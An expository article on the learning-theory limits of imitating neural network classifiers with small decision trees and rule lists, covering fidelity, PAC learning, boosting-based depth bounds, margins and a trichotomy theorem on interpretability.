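# Limits on approximating neural networks with small decision trees and rule lists

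## Trees, rule lists and the measure of fidelity

A neural network classifier labels inputs, such as medical records or stretches of DNA, by passing them through layers of arithmetic controlled by thousands or billions of numerical weights. A person can learn very little from the weights about which inputs get which label. A decision tree labels inputs using a series of yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow by hand. Networks are often more accurate and trees are easier to check, so researchers have long tried to train a network first and then build a tree that imitates it. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented one such algorithm, TREPAN, which runs a trained network on inputs it selects and grows a tree from the outputs.

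The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) calls the network the teacher and the tree a surrogate, meaning a readable model that approximates the teacher. Learning theory, the study of what algorithms can learn from data and what resources they need, puts limits on how small a surrogate can be and how fast an algorithm can find one.

### Classifiers, trees and lists

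Here, a classifier is a function f that labels every input 0 or 1. Some inputs are bit strings of length n, in which each bit records whether an object has a certain feature, such as being red or being made of metal (Servedio 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*). Others are vectors of real numbers, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. A neural network can take either kind of input. It typically computes a score and outputs 1 when the score passes a threshold.

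A small example will serve for most of what follows. An electronic lock receives three bits: whether it is day, whether the visitor has a valid badge, and whether the visitor has typed a valid code. By day the badge decides, and at night the code does. As a decision tree:

- Is it day?
  - Yes. Is the badge valid? If yes, open; if no, stay shut.
  - No. Is the code valid? If yes, open; if no, stay shut.

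The size of a tree is its number of leaves, the end points that carry a label, and here that is four. The depth is the number of questions on the longest path, here two. The same function as a rule list:

1. If it is day and the badge is valid, open.
2. If it is night and the code is valid, open.
3. Otherwise, stay shut.

Rivest (1987) introduced rule lists in *Learning Decision Lists*. Each rule pairs a label with a condition, which is an "and" of features or their negations. An input gets the label of the first rule whose condition it meets. The last condition always holds, so every input gets a label. Rivest described such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first.

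Any tree of depth k turns into a list whose rules test at most k features each. Rivest's proof takes two lines: write one rule for every leaf that outputs 1, with the answers along the path to that leaf as its condition, then add a final rule that outputs 0. The lock's list comes from its tree in exactly this way. The reverse fails. "Output 1 if any of these hundred features is present" is a list of single-feature rules, but a tree for it needs depth 100, because when every answer so far is no, the next feature still matters. (A neighbouring proof in Rivest's paper, about two other families of formulas, contains a false claim. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, gave a counterexample and a corrected proof, and the result on trees does not use that claim.)

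A list of single-feature rules is a tree with one long path and a leaf hanging off each question. For example, a different lock might follow the list "if the alarm is on, stay shut; if the badge is valid, open; if the code is valid, open; otherwise stay shut". The day-and-night lock can't be written this way, because a single-feature list has to start with one fact that settles the label by itself, and none of the six candidates does. If it is day, the label still depends on the badge. If the badge is valid, the label still depends on the time of day. The other four facts also leave the label undecided.

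Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's *Learning decision trees from random examples* (1989) measures this difference in shape by a tree's rank, which is the depth of the largest complete binary tree that fits inside it. The alarm lock has rank one and the day-and-night lock has rank two. Servedio credits Avrim Blum with observing that a tree of rank r is equivalent to a list whose rules each test at most r features. The rank is never more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of leaves, so a lopsided tree with 16 leaves, which may be 15 questions deep, can still be written as a list whose rules each test at most four features.

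All of this assumes that each question concerns one feature. On real vectors, the question usually compares one coordinate with a threshold, so every leaf covers a box with sides parallel to the axes, as *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) notes. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) leaves the set of permitted questions, called the split class, as a parameter of the theory. The choice of split class can greatly affect the number of leaves a tree needs. For example, a tree that can ask "is y greater than x?" needs only two leaves to copy exactly the classifier that outputs 1 above the diagonal of the unit square. A tree limited to single-coordinate questions has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Cutting the square into m vertical strips and choosing the best height in each takes 2m leaves and misclassifies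 1/(4m) of the area, so getting the error down to 1% takes 50 leaves.

More complex tests allow smaller trees, but each test is harder to read. TREPAN's tests check whether at least m of n conditions hold, so Craven and Shavlik counted the symbols in a tree as well as its nodes. Some limit on complexity is still needed because, as Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) point out in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard*, trees are interpretable only insofar as they are small.

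### Fidelity and accuracy

For inputs x drawn from a distribution D, the fidelity of a surrogate T to a network f is the probability that T(x) = f(x), and the error ε is one minus the fidelity. Accuracy, by contrast, is the probability that a model's output matches the true label y.

A surrogate can be accurate without being faithful. Suppose a network and a tree each get 900 of 1,000 test cases right, but their 100 mistakes fall on different cases. Both are 90% accurate, but they disagree on 200 cases, so the tree's fidelity is 80%. If they had made the same mistakes, its fidelity would have been 100%, and both would still have been 90% accurate.

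Craven and Shavlik's own results include a case like this. On the task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, their network and the extracted tree had similar accuracy on test examples, 90.6% and 87.6%, but fidelity was only 85.7%. With two labels, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so we can calculate from these three figures that both were wrong on about 3.8% of examples. The network was wrong on 9.4%, so the tree reproduced about two in five of its mistakes. Someone reading the tree to learn where the network goes wrong would have missed most of them.

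Fidelity does give a weak guarantee of accuracy. A surrogate that disagrees with the network on a fraction ε of inputs has an accuracy within ε of the network's. If the network beats a simple model by three percentage points and ε is 5%, the surrogate can lose the whole advantage. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found something similar in regression, where the output is a number and the score is R², the share of variance a model accounts for. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, a network scored 0.87 and an ordinary linear model 0.78. A linear surrogate trained to imitate the network matched its outputs with an R² of 0.92 but scored only 0.67 on the real costs, worse than the ordinary linear model. The size of this loss may not carry over to trees, but the distinction between fidelity and accuracy does.

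### What the algorithm gets to see

The standard account of learning starts with Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant gave the learner two routines. EXAMPLES returned random inputs on which the target function outputs 1, and ORACLE reported whether the target outputs 1 on an input the learner chose. The modern version, as Servedio sets it out, replaces EXAMPLES with random pairs (x, f(x)), whatever the value of f(x), with each x drawn independently from a distribution D that the learner does not know. For every D and every target f in an agreed class, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis with error at most ε. This is why it is called probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning.

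A surrogate's target is the network itself, so labelling an input only requires running the network. Checking a finished surrogate also takes little computation. If a tree disagrees with the network on more than a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that it agrees on all of m fresh random inputs is below (1 − ε)^m. About 460 agreements in a row are therefore enough to establish at least 99% fidelity with 99% confidence.

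Choosing a tree from a large class takes more data, but still a feasible amount. By Servedio's bound, with (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) examples, any member of a finite class H that fits all of them has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. There are fewer than 10^42 trees with 16 leaves over 100 yes-or-no features. Because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of trees, roughly 10,000 examples suffice for 1% error at 99% confidence. The bound doesn't provide a way to find a tree that fits, and there are too many trees to try them all.

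Rivest's lists can be found efficiently when k, the maximum number of features a rule may test, is fixed. The procedure searches all possible conditions for one that covers one or more remaining examples, all with the same label. It makes that condition the next rule, deletes the examples it covers, and repeats. If some list of this kind fits the data, the procedure cannot get stuck, because the first rule in that list that covers a remaining example always qualifies. With 100 features and k = 2, there are about 20,000 conditions, which a computer can search quickly. But the resulting list may have far more rules than necessary, and the procedure can stall if no such list represents the network exactly.

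Rivest's procedure is an instance of proper learning, in which the hypothesis must belong to the same class as the target. This requirement matters little in many applications, where any accurate predictor will do, but it is essential for surrogates, because without it the learner could return the network itself, which has perfect fidelity. For trees, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning*, call learning strictly proper when the output tree may have no more leaves than the smallest tree that computes the target, and weakly proper when it may have more.

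Valiant's ORACLE corresponds to query access, the ability to run the network on any input. Query access can make it much easier to find which inputs matter. Suppose a network on 1,000 bits depends on only a few of them, and we have two inputs that give different outputs. We can change half of the bits in which they differ and see which of the two outputs the network returns. Each such query halves the number of candidate bits, so at most ten queries will isolate one bit that matters. Servedio reports that no known algorithm for this problem using only random examples does better than roughly n^k time when k of the n bits matter. TREPAN uses queries because few training examples remain deep in a tree. It generates new inputs that satisfy all the answers on the path so far and labels them with the network. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, every split was based on at least 1,000 inputs.

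White-box access also gives the algorithm the network's weights and internal activations. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) defines PAC-distillation for this setting, keeping Valiant's success criterion but making the network part of the input. The algorithm can use the weights to answer any query, so distillation is never harder than learning. However, the distribution D is still unknown, and the algorithm must still translate the weights into a tree.

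### Existence, search and location

Disputes about surrogates often confuse three questions, two of which are whether a small surrogate exists and whether an algorithm can find it in reasonable time. Whether it exists depends only on the network, the distribution, the split class and the permitted error, not on any algorithm, and Bressan and colleagues explicitly set computation aside. Whether an algorithm can find it depends on all of these and on the kind of access the algorithm has.

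An overall fidelity score also doesn't show which inputs the surrogate gets wrong. Suppose that only 2% of the lock's visitors come at night, and that for half of those the badge and the code disagree. The two-leaf tree "open if the badge is valid" is then 99% faithful to the lock. All of its errors come at night, when it matches the lock only half the time and opens for people who have a badge and no code. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review, describes reporting fidelity separately for each label when data are imbalanced. That would not isolate the problem here, because the errors are concentrated in a region of inputs rather than in one label.

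Three views of surrogates emphasize different questions. Bressan and colleagues argue in general form that small copies often exist, relying largely on boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one. They credit Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) with using similar arguments earlier for linear classifiers. On the opposing side, Boix-Adserà warns against expecting arbitrary networks to reduce to simpler models, and Koch, Strassle and Tan have proved that finding a small tree can be NP-hard even when one exists. A third group objects to average agreement as a target. Eshbaugh bases this objection on experiments with linear surrogates, and *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) bases it on theorems about surrogates that rank candidate designs. In that setting, a model with near-perfect average fit can still rank the worst candidate first. Rudin (2019), whom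 Kumar cites, would train a readable model from the start in high-stakes settings instead of copying a network.

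## The case that small trees exist: boosting weak splits into an accurate tree

The case for small surrogates rests on a requirement that sounds easy to meet. For every distribution of inputs, some tree of depth at most d must agree with the network slightly more often than a coin flip would. Its error must be at most 1/2 − γ for some fixed γ > 0, called the edge. Bressan and colleagues prove that if this holds, then every distribution also has a tree with error at most ε, whose depth is bounded in terms of d, γ and ε. The bound does not depend on the network's size, so large and small networks get the same guarantee as long as shallow trees have the same edge on both.

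The proof adapts an older result about how people build trees in practice. The widely used programs C4.5 and CART grow a tree greedily from the root, and for years theorists could say little about why they worked. Kearns and Mansour (1996), in *On the Boosting Ability of Top-Down Decision Tree Learning Algorithms*, showed that such programs are boosting algorithms. If there is always a question with at most 49% error, they can reach 1% error with a tree whose size is constant, meaning it doesn't grow with the number of features. That constant can be enormous, though, and its size determines whether the result helps anyone understand a network.

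### Growing the tree

The procedure starts with a single leaf labeled with the network's more common output. It then replaces leaves with questions, labeling each new leaf with the more common output among the inputs that reach it. Choosing a question requires a score for how much each candidate helps.

The tree's error, the obvious score, can miss real progress. If the network outputs 1 on 30% of the inputs at a leaf, the leaf is labeled 0 and its error is 30%. A question might split those inputs into equal halves, with the network outputting 1 on 10% of one half and 50% of the other. The average error is still 30%, so the score doesn't improve, even though one half is now nearly pure.

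Kearns and Mansour's remedy is a potential that falls in cases like this. If q is the fraction of inputs at a leaf on which the network outputs 1, the leaf's potential is √(q(1−q)), which is 0 when the leaf is pure and 1/2 when the labels are evenly split. (They use twice this quantity, which doesn't affect the argument.) The tree's potential is the average over its leaves, weighted by the probability that an input reaches each one. A leaf's error is the smaller of q and 1−q, which is never more than √(q(1−q)), so a tree with potential below ε has error below ε. In the example, the question lowers the potential from 0.458 to 0.400.

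The next step is to show that an edge always produces a drop like this, but it may not when one label is more common than the other at a leaf. If the network outputs 1 on 70% of the inputs at a leaf, the constant answer "always 1" has an edge of 0.2 but doesn't divide the inputs. Kearns and Mansour therefore apply the edge assumption to a rebalanced version of the leaf, reweighting the inputs so that each label has half the total weight. Any constant answer then has error exactly 1/2, so a question with an edge has to separate the labels to some extent.

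We can work out how much this helps. Let a be the fraction of the leaf's 1-inputs for which the answer is yes, and b the same fraction for its 0-inputs. On the rebalanced leaf, the question's error is 1/2 − (a−b)/2, so an edge of γ means that a − b is at least 2γ. Splitting the leaf multiplies its potential by

√(ab) + √((1−a)(1−b)).

This factor doesn't contain q, so a question that helps on the rebalanced leaf helps by the same proportion on the real one. *Top-down decision tree learning as information based boosting* (Takimoto and Maruoka, 2003) proves this as a separate proposition. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the factor is at most √(1−4γ²), which is at most 1 − 2γ². In the running example, the edge on the rebalanced leaf is about 0.24, which guarantees that the potential drops by at least 11%. The actual drop is 13%.

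### From potential to depth

Kearns and Mansour split one leaf at a time, choosing the leaf and question that lower the potential most, and they bound the number of splits. Bressan and colleagues wanted to bound depth, so their version splits every leaf in each round, and each question can be a whole tree of depth d. Each round then adds at most d levels and multiplies the total potential by at most 1 − 2γ².

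The potential starts at 1/2 or less. After r rounds, the error is therefore at most ½(1−2γ²)^r, which is at most ½e^(−2γ²r). This reaches ε when r = (1/2γ²) ln(1/2ε), so some tree with error at most ε has a depth of about

(d/2γ²) · ln(1/2ε),

with the number of rounds rounded up. For 99% fidelity and single questions (ε = 0.01 and d = 1), the logarithm is 3.91 and the bound works out as follows.

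| Edge γ | Error of the weak question | Levels | Most leaves a tree of that depth can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | 13 | 8,192 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 22 | 4.2 million |
| 0.1 | 40% | 196 | about 10^59 |

Only the tree in the top row is close to readable. Keeping the sharper factor √(1−4γ²) reduces the three depths to 8, 18 and 192, which brings the top row down to 256 leaves but makes no practical difference to the bottom row. These are worst-case counts. An actual tree may stop early on most paths, because a pure leaf needs no more questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

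The tree's required depth grows faster as the edge shrinks than as the permitted error does. At an edge of 0.3, halving the permitted error adds about four levels, which multiplies the possible number of leaves by about 14, while halving the edge multiplies the number of levels by four.

A better algorithm could not remove the dependence on the edge. Kearns and Mansour, using an idea from Yoav Freund, consider a single randomised question that gives the right label with probability 1/2 + γ, independently each time. A tree can do no better than ask it repeatedly and take the majority answer, which requires a depth of order (1/γ²) log(1/ε) to reach error ε. At an edge of 0.1, the majority needs roughly 130 answers to be right 99% of the time, so the 196 levels in the table are not just an artefact of a loose proof. Real features can do much better if their mistakes complement one another, but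 an edge alone doesn't show that they do.

The size bound also depends strongly on the potential used to score splits. By default, CART uses the Gini criterion, 4q(1−q), and C4.5 uses entropy. Kearns and Mansour proved their strongest bound, (1/ε)^(c/γ²) for some constant c, for the square-root potential, which neither program used by default. Their bound for entropy is (1/ε)^(c·log(1/ε)/γ²), and their bound for Gini is exponential in 1/ε². The bounds differ because of nearly pure leaves. When q is small, a split is only guaranteed to lower the Gini score by order γ²q², while the score itself is of order q, so the guaranteed progress nearly stops. With the square root, the guaranteed drop is always a fixed share of the remaining score. CART and C4.5 may do better than their guarantees, since Kearns and Mansour had no matching lower bounds for Gini and entropy.

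### An edge under every distribution

The assumption must hold for every distribution over the inputs, which makes it much stronger than it looks. Consider the day-and-night lock, which checks the badge by day and the code at night. If all eight combinations of the three bits are equally likely, predicting from the badge alone is right 75% of the time, an edge of 0.25. Now suppose that every visitor has either a badge or a code, but not both, that the two groups are equal in size, and that half of each group come by day. The lock then opens for half of the badge holders, and also for half of the code holders, half of the daytime visitors and half of the night-time visitors. No single feature has any edge, so the theorem with d = 1 doesn't apply to the lock. It does apply with d = 2, but only because the lock is itself a tree of depth two.

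Greedy programs can fail badly even when a small accurate tree exists. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, in which the label is 1 exactly when two particular features out of n differ. A tree with four leaves computes this function. Under the uniform distribution, however, no single feature is correlated with the label, so a program that scores one feature at a time can't distinguish the two that matter from the rest. It may build a tree with on the order of 2^n leaves before it does better than guessing. Bressan and colleagues allow weak trees of depth two, which removes the obstacle to proving that a small accurate tree exists, but finding those weak trees still requires searching through pairs of features.

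The proof uses only the rebalanced distributions at the nodes of the tree, which *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* calls "filtered-and-rebalanced" versions of the original. That 2020 paper treats the assumption as the condition on which the whole result depends. *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (2022) likewise relies on a milder assumption tied to a specific distribution. These distributions become known only as the tree grows, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know in advance whether a network has a small surrogate. Kearns and Mansour remark that the weakened assumption holds if and only if their algorithm performs well, so the assumption in that form explains a success after the fact. Measuring an edge on the original data can't replace it, because the edge may vanish two levels down.

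Kearns and Mansour's guarantee also doesn't relate the size of the tree they build to the size of the optimal tree, as *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) points out. Even if a ten-leaf tree could copy a network, the bound would still allow billions of leaves when the splits have only a tiny edge over random guessing.

### How a margin supplies the edge

The argument requires an edge under all distributions at once, and a margin in the network guarantees this. Suppose every feature is +1 or −1, and the classifier outputs +1 when the weighted vote Σwᵢxᵢ is positive and −1 when it is negative, with the weights scaled so that their absolute values sum to one. The vote has margin m if |Σwᵢxᵢ| is always at least m.

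Let y be the output. On every input, y·Σwᵢxᵢ is at least m, so its average under any distribution is also at least m. This average equals the sum of the averages of y·xᵢ, each multiplied by wᵢ. Because the absolute values of the weights sum to one, at least one feature must have an average y·xᵢ of at least m in absolute value. The average of y·xᵢ is the probability that the feature agrees with the output minus the probability that it disagrees, so either that feature or its negation matches the output with probability at least 1/2 + m/2, an edge of m/2.

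For example, a majority vote of five features gives each a weight of 1/5. The closest result is three to two, so the margin is 1/5 and the edge is 0.1. The bound for 99% fidelity is then the 196 levels in the bottom row of the table. But a tree that asks about the five features in turn, and stops as soon as three agree, has depth five and 20 leaves and copies the vote exactly. The general bound can thus be wildly pessimistic about a particular classifier. (With more voters the margin shrinks further, and for large majorities small trees really don't exist.)

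Kearns and Mansour also cite a result that single questions have an edge under every distribution only if a weighted vote of those questions can approximate the classifier. So with d = 1, the theorem applies only to classifiers that a weighted vote of single questions can approximate, and with larger d, to those that a weighted vote of depth-d trees can approximate. If a network's output depends on combinations of many features, as the lock's does on a small scale, d has to grow before there is any edge to boost.

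*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) extends the margin argument to real-valued features between −1 and 1, using questions of the form "is xᵢ at least θ?". If a weighted sum of the features with total weight one classifies every example with margin at least m, then under any distribution and for any α > 0, some question of this form is right with probability at least 1/2 + m/2 − α. The proof counts the edges of a graph that joins each question to the examples it classifies correctly. The bound can also be proved by choosing a question at random. Suppose all weights are positive, which flipping the signs of some features ensures. If feature i is chosen with probability wᵢ and the threshold is chosen uniformly between −1 and 1, the answer is yes with probability 1/2 + ½Σwᵢxᵢ. This random question is therefore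 right with probability at least 1/2 + m/2 on each input, so some fixed question must do as well on average over the distribution.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also proved a finite-sample version. With on the order of (n + log(1/δ))/m² examples for n features, the question that does best on the sample has an edge of at least m/4 − α on new inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. Combined with Kearns and Mansour's theorem, this gives trees of size (1/ε)^O(1/m²), regardless of the number of features. Moshkovitz and colleagues present this as a guarantee for a "CART-type" algorithm, which has to mean one that uses the square-root potential, since Kearns and Mansour's bound for CART's own criterion is far weaker. The margin result allows any correlations between features, whereas several earlier analyses of greedy tree-building assumed independent features or a uniform distribution. This matters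 for medical data, where age is correlated with many diseases.

Two other theorems in the paper show how much the result depends on the margin. If the features have no fixed range, then for any tree size, there is a set of points in the plane that a straight line separates perfectly but every tree of that size classifies barely better than chance. Keeping points with different labels far apart doesn't guarantee a small tree either. When they differ by at least 2r in some coordinate, a tree of depth 6n/r can fit the data perfectly, but it may have exponentially many leaves. On the parity function, whose label depends on whether the number of positive features is odd or even, any tree with accuracy 1/2 + a needs at least a·2^n leaves. For 20 features and 60% accuracy, that is more than 100,000 leaves.

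### Margins in real data

Moshkovitz and colleagues measured margins on 13 standard datasets, with features scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The labels were recorded outcomes rather than a network's outputs, but the results give some idea of how large margins are in practice. A weighted sum usually can't separate real data perfectly, so they first removed the examples that a linear classifier got wrong. On ten of the 13 datasets, they removed at most 21% of the examples, and they concluded that these data are approximately linearly separable.

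The margins were less encouraging. After the removals, they ranged from 0.000002 to 0.33, and only four exceeded 0.1. Three of those four required removing between 21% and 35% of the examples. The fourth came from a bank's marketing data, where 11% of labels were positive and 10% of the examples were removed, almost enough to eliminate every positive example. Even the largest margin gives a depth bound of 72 levels at 1% error.

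Actual trees did far better than this bound. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the margin was 0.02, which taken at face value gives a bound of nearly 20,000 levels. A standard tree learner reached 100% test accuracy (to the nearest point) with about 11 questions. On the census dataset "adult", the same learner used 414 questions and reached 83% accuracy. The margin explains neither result well. Evidently, some data can be fit by small trees for reasons unrelated to a large margin in the original features.

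The paper's own algorithm avoids large trees by producing a risk score, which is a short list of conditions with one point for each that holds and a threshold for the total. A risk score with T conditions can be written as a tree of depth T that tests the same condition at every node on a given level. That tree can have 2^T leaves, while the score takes T lines to write down. With a margin of m, the algorithm needs only on the order of (1/m²) log(1/ε) conditions. This is also the depth in the tree bound, which suggests that the huge leaf counts come largely from requiring the model to be a tree.

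The scores were the simplest of four kinds of model on nine datasets, and their accuracy was the best or within three percentage points of the best on nine. On "adult", six conditions were enough for 81% accuracy. But the failures were substantial. For spam detection, the score had about six conditions and 79% accuracy, against 92% for a tree with 154 questions. On a diabetes dataset, it averaged about two conditions and 65% accuracy, the same as always predicting the more common label. The algorithm stops when no question has a weighted accuracy above 51%, so we would expect very short, inaccurate scores when the edge disappears early.

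### Fewer nodes, or fewer inputs

Later work has mostly tried to get around the leaf count in one of two ways. The first is to let branches rejoin. In the five-feature vote, only the tally of the answers so far matters, not their order. Merging nodes with the same tally turns the tree into a branching program and reduces the number of questions from 19 to nine. *Boosting Based on Divide and Merge* (Takimoto, Koya and Maruoka, 2004) proposes a merging scheme that keeps the program to a moderate size while improving nearly as fast as a method that never merges. *What killed the Convex Booster ?* (2022) derives a rate for boosting with merged nodes that is exponentially better than its rate for trees. However, many paths can lead to the same node after merging, so a reader can no longer explain a label by citing the one list of conditions that leads to its leaf.

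The alternative is to copy only part of the network's behaviour. *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) combines a short decision list with a black-box model that handles the inputs the list doesn't cover. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) does the same with trees. Its simplest method grows an ordinary CART tree, then changes some of the leaves so that inputs reaching them are passed to the black box.

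This seems wasteful, since the tree is built without regard for which inputs it will hand over. Schwartz and colleagues prove a limit on the waste by comparing the method with an ideal one that uses the best possible tree and hands over the same share of inputs. The gap in error is at most ⅛(1+2ε)² + δ + α, where ε measures how far the CART tree falls short of the best tree that never defers, δ is the loss from choosing leaves to convert imperfectly, and α measures how unevenly the black box's accuracy varies across inputs. They cite Kearns and Mansour for the claim that ε can approach zero. If it does, and δ and α are also small, the gap is at most about 12.5 percentage points. That guarantee is loose, but on 15 real datasets the simple method and two more elaborate ones came within 0.6 points of each other on average. Gaps on some small datasets reached 10.9 points.

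They also tried the approach on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. One model identifies readable concepts in each photograph, and another predicts the species from them. A tree of depth eight, with a black box as backup, matched the accuracy of a system whose second stage was a network with 60,000 parameters. The tree classified 57% of the images without the black box.

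## The theorem that sorts classifiers into three cases

The boosting bound assumes an edge and gives a tree whose depth grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. It doesn't cover classifiers with no edge or establish whether the depth has to grow. Bressan and colleagues settled most of this with a theorem that places every combination of a classifier and a split class in one of three cases. Either there is a distribution on which no tree is accurate, or accurate trees always exist but nothing limits their depth, or a single fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy. If the split class is simple, in a sense defined below, the required depth never grows at an intermediate rate, such as in proportion to 1/ε.

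### Approximable and interpretable

Bressan and colleagues call a classifier c, such as a network, approximable by a split class H if, for every distribution and every ε > 0, some finite tree with questions from H has error at most ε. The tree can be arbitrarily deep.

A classifier c is interpretable by H if there is a function f, depending only on the error ε, that meets the following condition. For every distribution P, some tree of depth at most f(ε) has error at most ε, for all ε below a starting value that may depend on P. If this holds for every P and all ε, c is uniformly interpretable. This definition of "interpretable" is broad, since a classifier that needs a tree with a million levels still qualifies.

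The definition is broader than it looks because it allows a starting value. Suppose the required depth is at most a polynomial in 1/ε for every distribution, but the degree of that polynomial has no upper bound across distributions. Then no single polynomial works as f. But 2^(1/ε) exceeds every polynomial in 1/ε once ε is small enough, so c is still interpretable, with f(ε) = 2^(1/ε).

The theorem also uses a measure of how rich the split class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some question in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest shattered set, or infinity if there is no largest. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension three, because they can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen. If the four points form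 a convex quadrilateral, for instance, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

For a split class of finite VC dimension, exactly one of these statements is true:

1. c is not approximable by H.
2. c is approximable by H but not interpretable.
3. c is uniformly interpretable by H at constant depth. There is a number κ, depending only on c and H, such that every distribution and every ε > 0 has a tree of depth at most κ with error at most ε.

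Any limit on depth, even one as weak as 2^(1/ε), therefore implies a constant limit. Bressan and colleagues contrast this with how quickly a learner's error falls as its training set grows, where some problems have exponential rates and others have linear ones.

### A disc and three sets of questions

A disc in the plane can fall into any of the three cases. Let c output 1 on the disc of radius one around the origin and 0 elsewhere.

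Suppose first that the tree can only compare the horizontal coordinate with thresholds. The centre of the disc and the point two units above it have the same horizontal coordinate, so every tree gives them the same label. If each is drawn half the time, every tree has error 1/2, so the disc is not approximable.

Trees can approximate the disc if they are allowed to test which side of any straight line the input lies on. Bressan and colleagues point to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest stored example. This classifier divides the plane into finitely many cells with straight edges, so a tree can reproduce it. With enough stored examples, a variant of it reaches any accuracy under any distribution. They expect the number of cells to grow without limit as the distribution concentrates near the circle.

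We can confirm by counting that this growth is unavoidable. We place 1,000 points around the circle, alternately on it and just outside it, and close enough to it that all of them are corners of one convex polygon. Neighbouring points have different labels. A line cuts the ring of points in at most two places, so s lines cut it into at most 2s runs. The tree gives every point in a run the same label, but the correct labels alternate, so it gets about half of them wrong. It therefore makes at least 500 − s mistakes, and needs at least 250 different lines to get the error down to 25%. For a million points, it needs at least 250,000. The depth can grow more slowly, since a tree of depth 18 can contain more than 250,000 questions, but it still grows without limit as points are added.

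The disc becomes uniformly interpretable when it has a margin, meaning that no inputs fall in the ring between radius 1 and radius 1 + μ. A polygon drawn inside this ring separates the labels perfectly, and a tree can check its sides one by one. An octagon is enough for μ = 0.1, giving a tree with eight questions and nine leaves, while 23 sides are enough for μ = 0.01. The same tree has zero error under every distribution with this margin. In higher dimensions, the number of sides depends on both the margin and the dimension.

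*Boosting Simple Learners*, by Alon, Gonen and colleagues (2020), helps explain the difference between the last two cases. It proves that with almost any standard class of questions, every finite labelled sample has some positive edge, whatever its labels. This includes the alternating points around the disc, but their edge shrinks towards zero as points are added, so no single positive edge holds for all samples. When there is a margin, the same positive edge holds for every sample.

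### Mixing ever harder distributions

To prove the theorem, Bressan and colleagues first show that any limit on depth implies that an edge exists. Suppose that for every depth, there is a distribution on which all trees of that depth are wrong more than 25% of the time. The alternating points supply such distributions for the disc. The aim is to show that no function f can limit the depth in this case.

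For example, when f(ε) = 1/ε, we can choose a distribution P₁ on which every tree of depth 8 has error above 1/4, a distribution P₂ on which every tree of depth 16 has error above 1/4, a P₃ for depth 32, and so on. For the disc, 1,024 alternating points are enough for P₁, 262,144 for P₂, and about 17 billion for P₃. We then combine these into one distribution P, which draws from each Pₙ with probability 2^(−n).

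A tree of depth 8 is wrong on more than a quarter of the inputs from P₁, which make up half of P, so its total error exceeds 1/8. But f allows a depth of only 8 for an error of 1/8. Likewise, a tree of depth 16 has an error above 1/16 because of P₂ alone. In general, f fails at ε = 2^(−n)/4 for every n. These values get arbitrarily small, so f fails even if the bound only has to hold for ε below some starting value.

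The same construction works however fast f grows, because each Pₙ can be chosen based on the depth f allows. A classifier that is interpretable at some rate f must therefore have a single depth d at which every distribution has a tree with error at most 1/4, and so an edge of at least 1/4. This part of the proof doesn't use the VC dimension.

### From an edge to a constant depth

Given an edge, boosting gives a depth that grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. Removing the logarithm requires a different argument, which starts with a game. An opponent picks an input from a finite set S, we pick a tree of depth d, and we win if the tree labels the input correctly. Because of the edge, if we know the opponent's probability of picking each input, we can choose a tree that lets us win with probability at least 3/4.

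By von Neumann's minimax theorem, we do equally well if we have to commit first, provided we can choose at random. So there is one probability distribution over trees such that, for every input in S, a tree drawn from it is right with probability at least 3/4. A majority vote of three features is a simple example with a smaller edge. On every input, a feature picked at random from the three agrees with the vote with probability at least 2/3.

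Next, draw m trees from this distribution and take their majority vote. On any one input, the vote is very likely to be right if m is large. The standard calculation gives about 8 ln |S| trees for the vote to be right on every input in S, where |S| is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that is 111 trees. This number grows with |S|, so making it constant requires another step.

That step is uniform convergence, which *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) states in a convenient form. If a class of classifiers has VC dimension V, then with m random examples, the chance that any classifier's average output on the sample is more than t away from its true average is at most

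8(em/V)^V · e^(−mt²/32),

where outputs are +1 or −1. The bound covers all classifiers in the class at once, even if there are infinitely many.

Here the roles are reversed, so the trees are the random examples and each input acts as a classifier that sorts trees by the label they give it. The VC dimension of this reversed family is called the dual VC dimension. It is finite whenever the original one is, though Alon and colleagues note that the general bound is exponential, at most 2^(v+1) − 1 for a class of VC dimension v. Since this bound doesn't depend on the size of S, some fixed number m of trees gives the right majority on every input in S.

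A single tree can compute the vote. A copy of the second tree goes under every leaf of the first, a copy of the third under every leaf of the second, and so on. Each final leaf is then labeled with the majority of the m answers on its path. The resulting tree has depth at most m·d and matches c exactly on S, so in this case a tree within that depth can be exact on any finite list of rare inputs.

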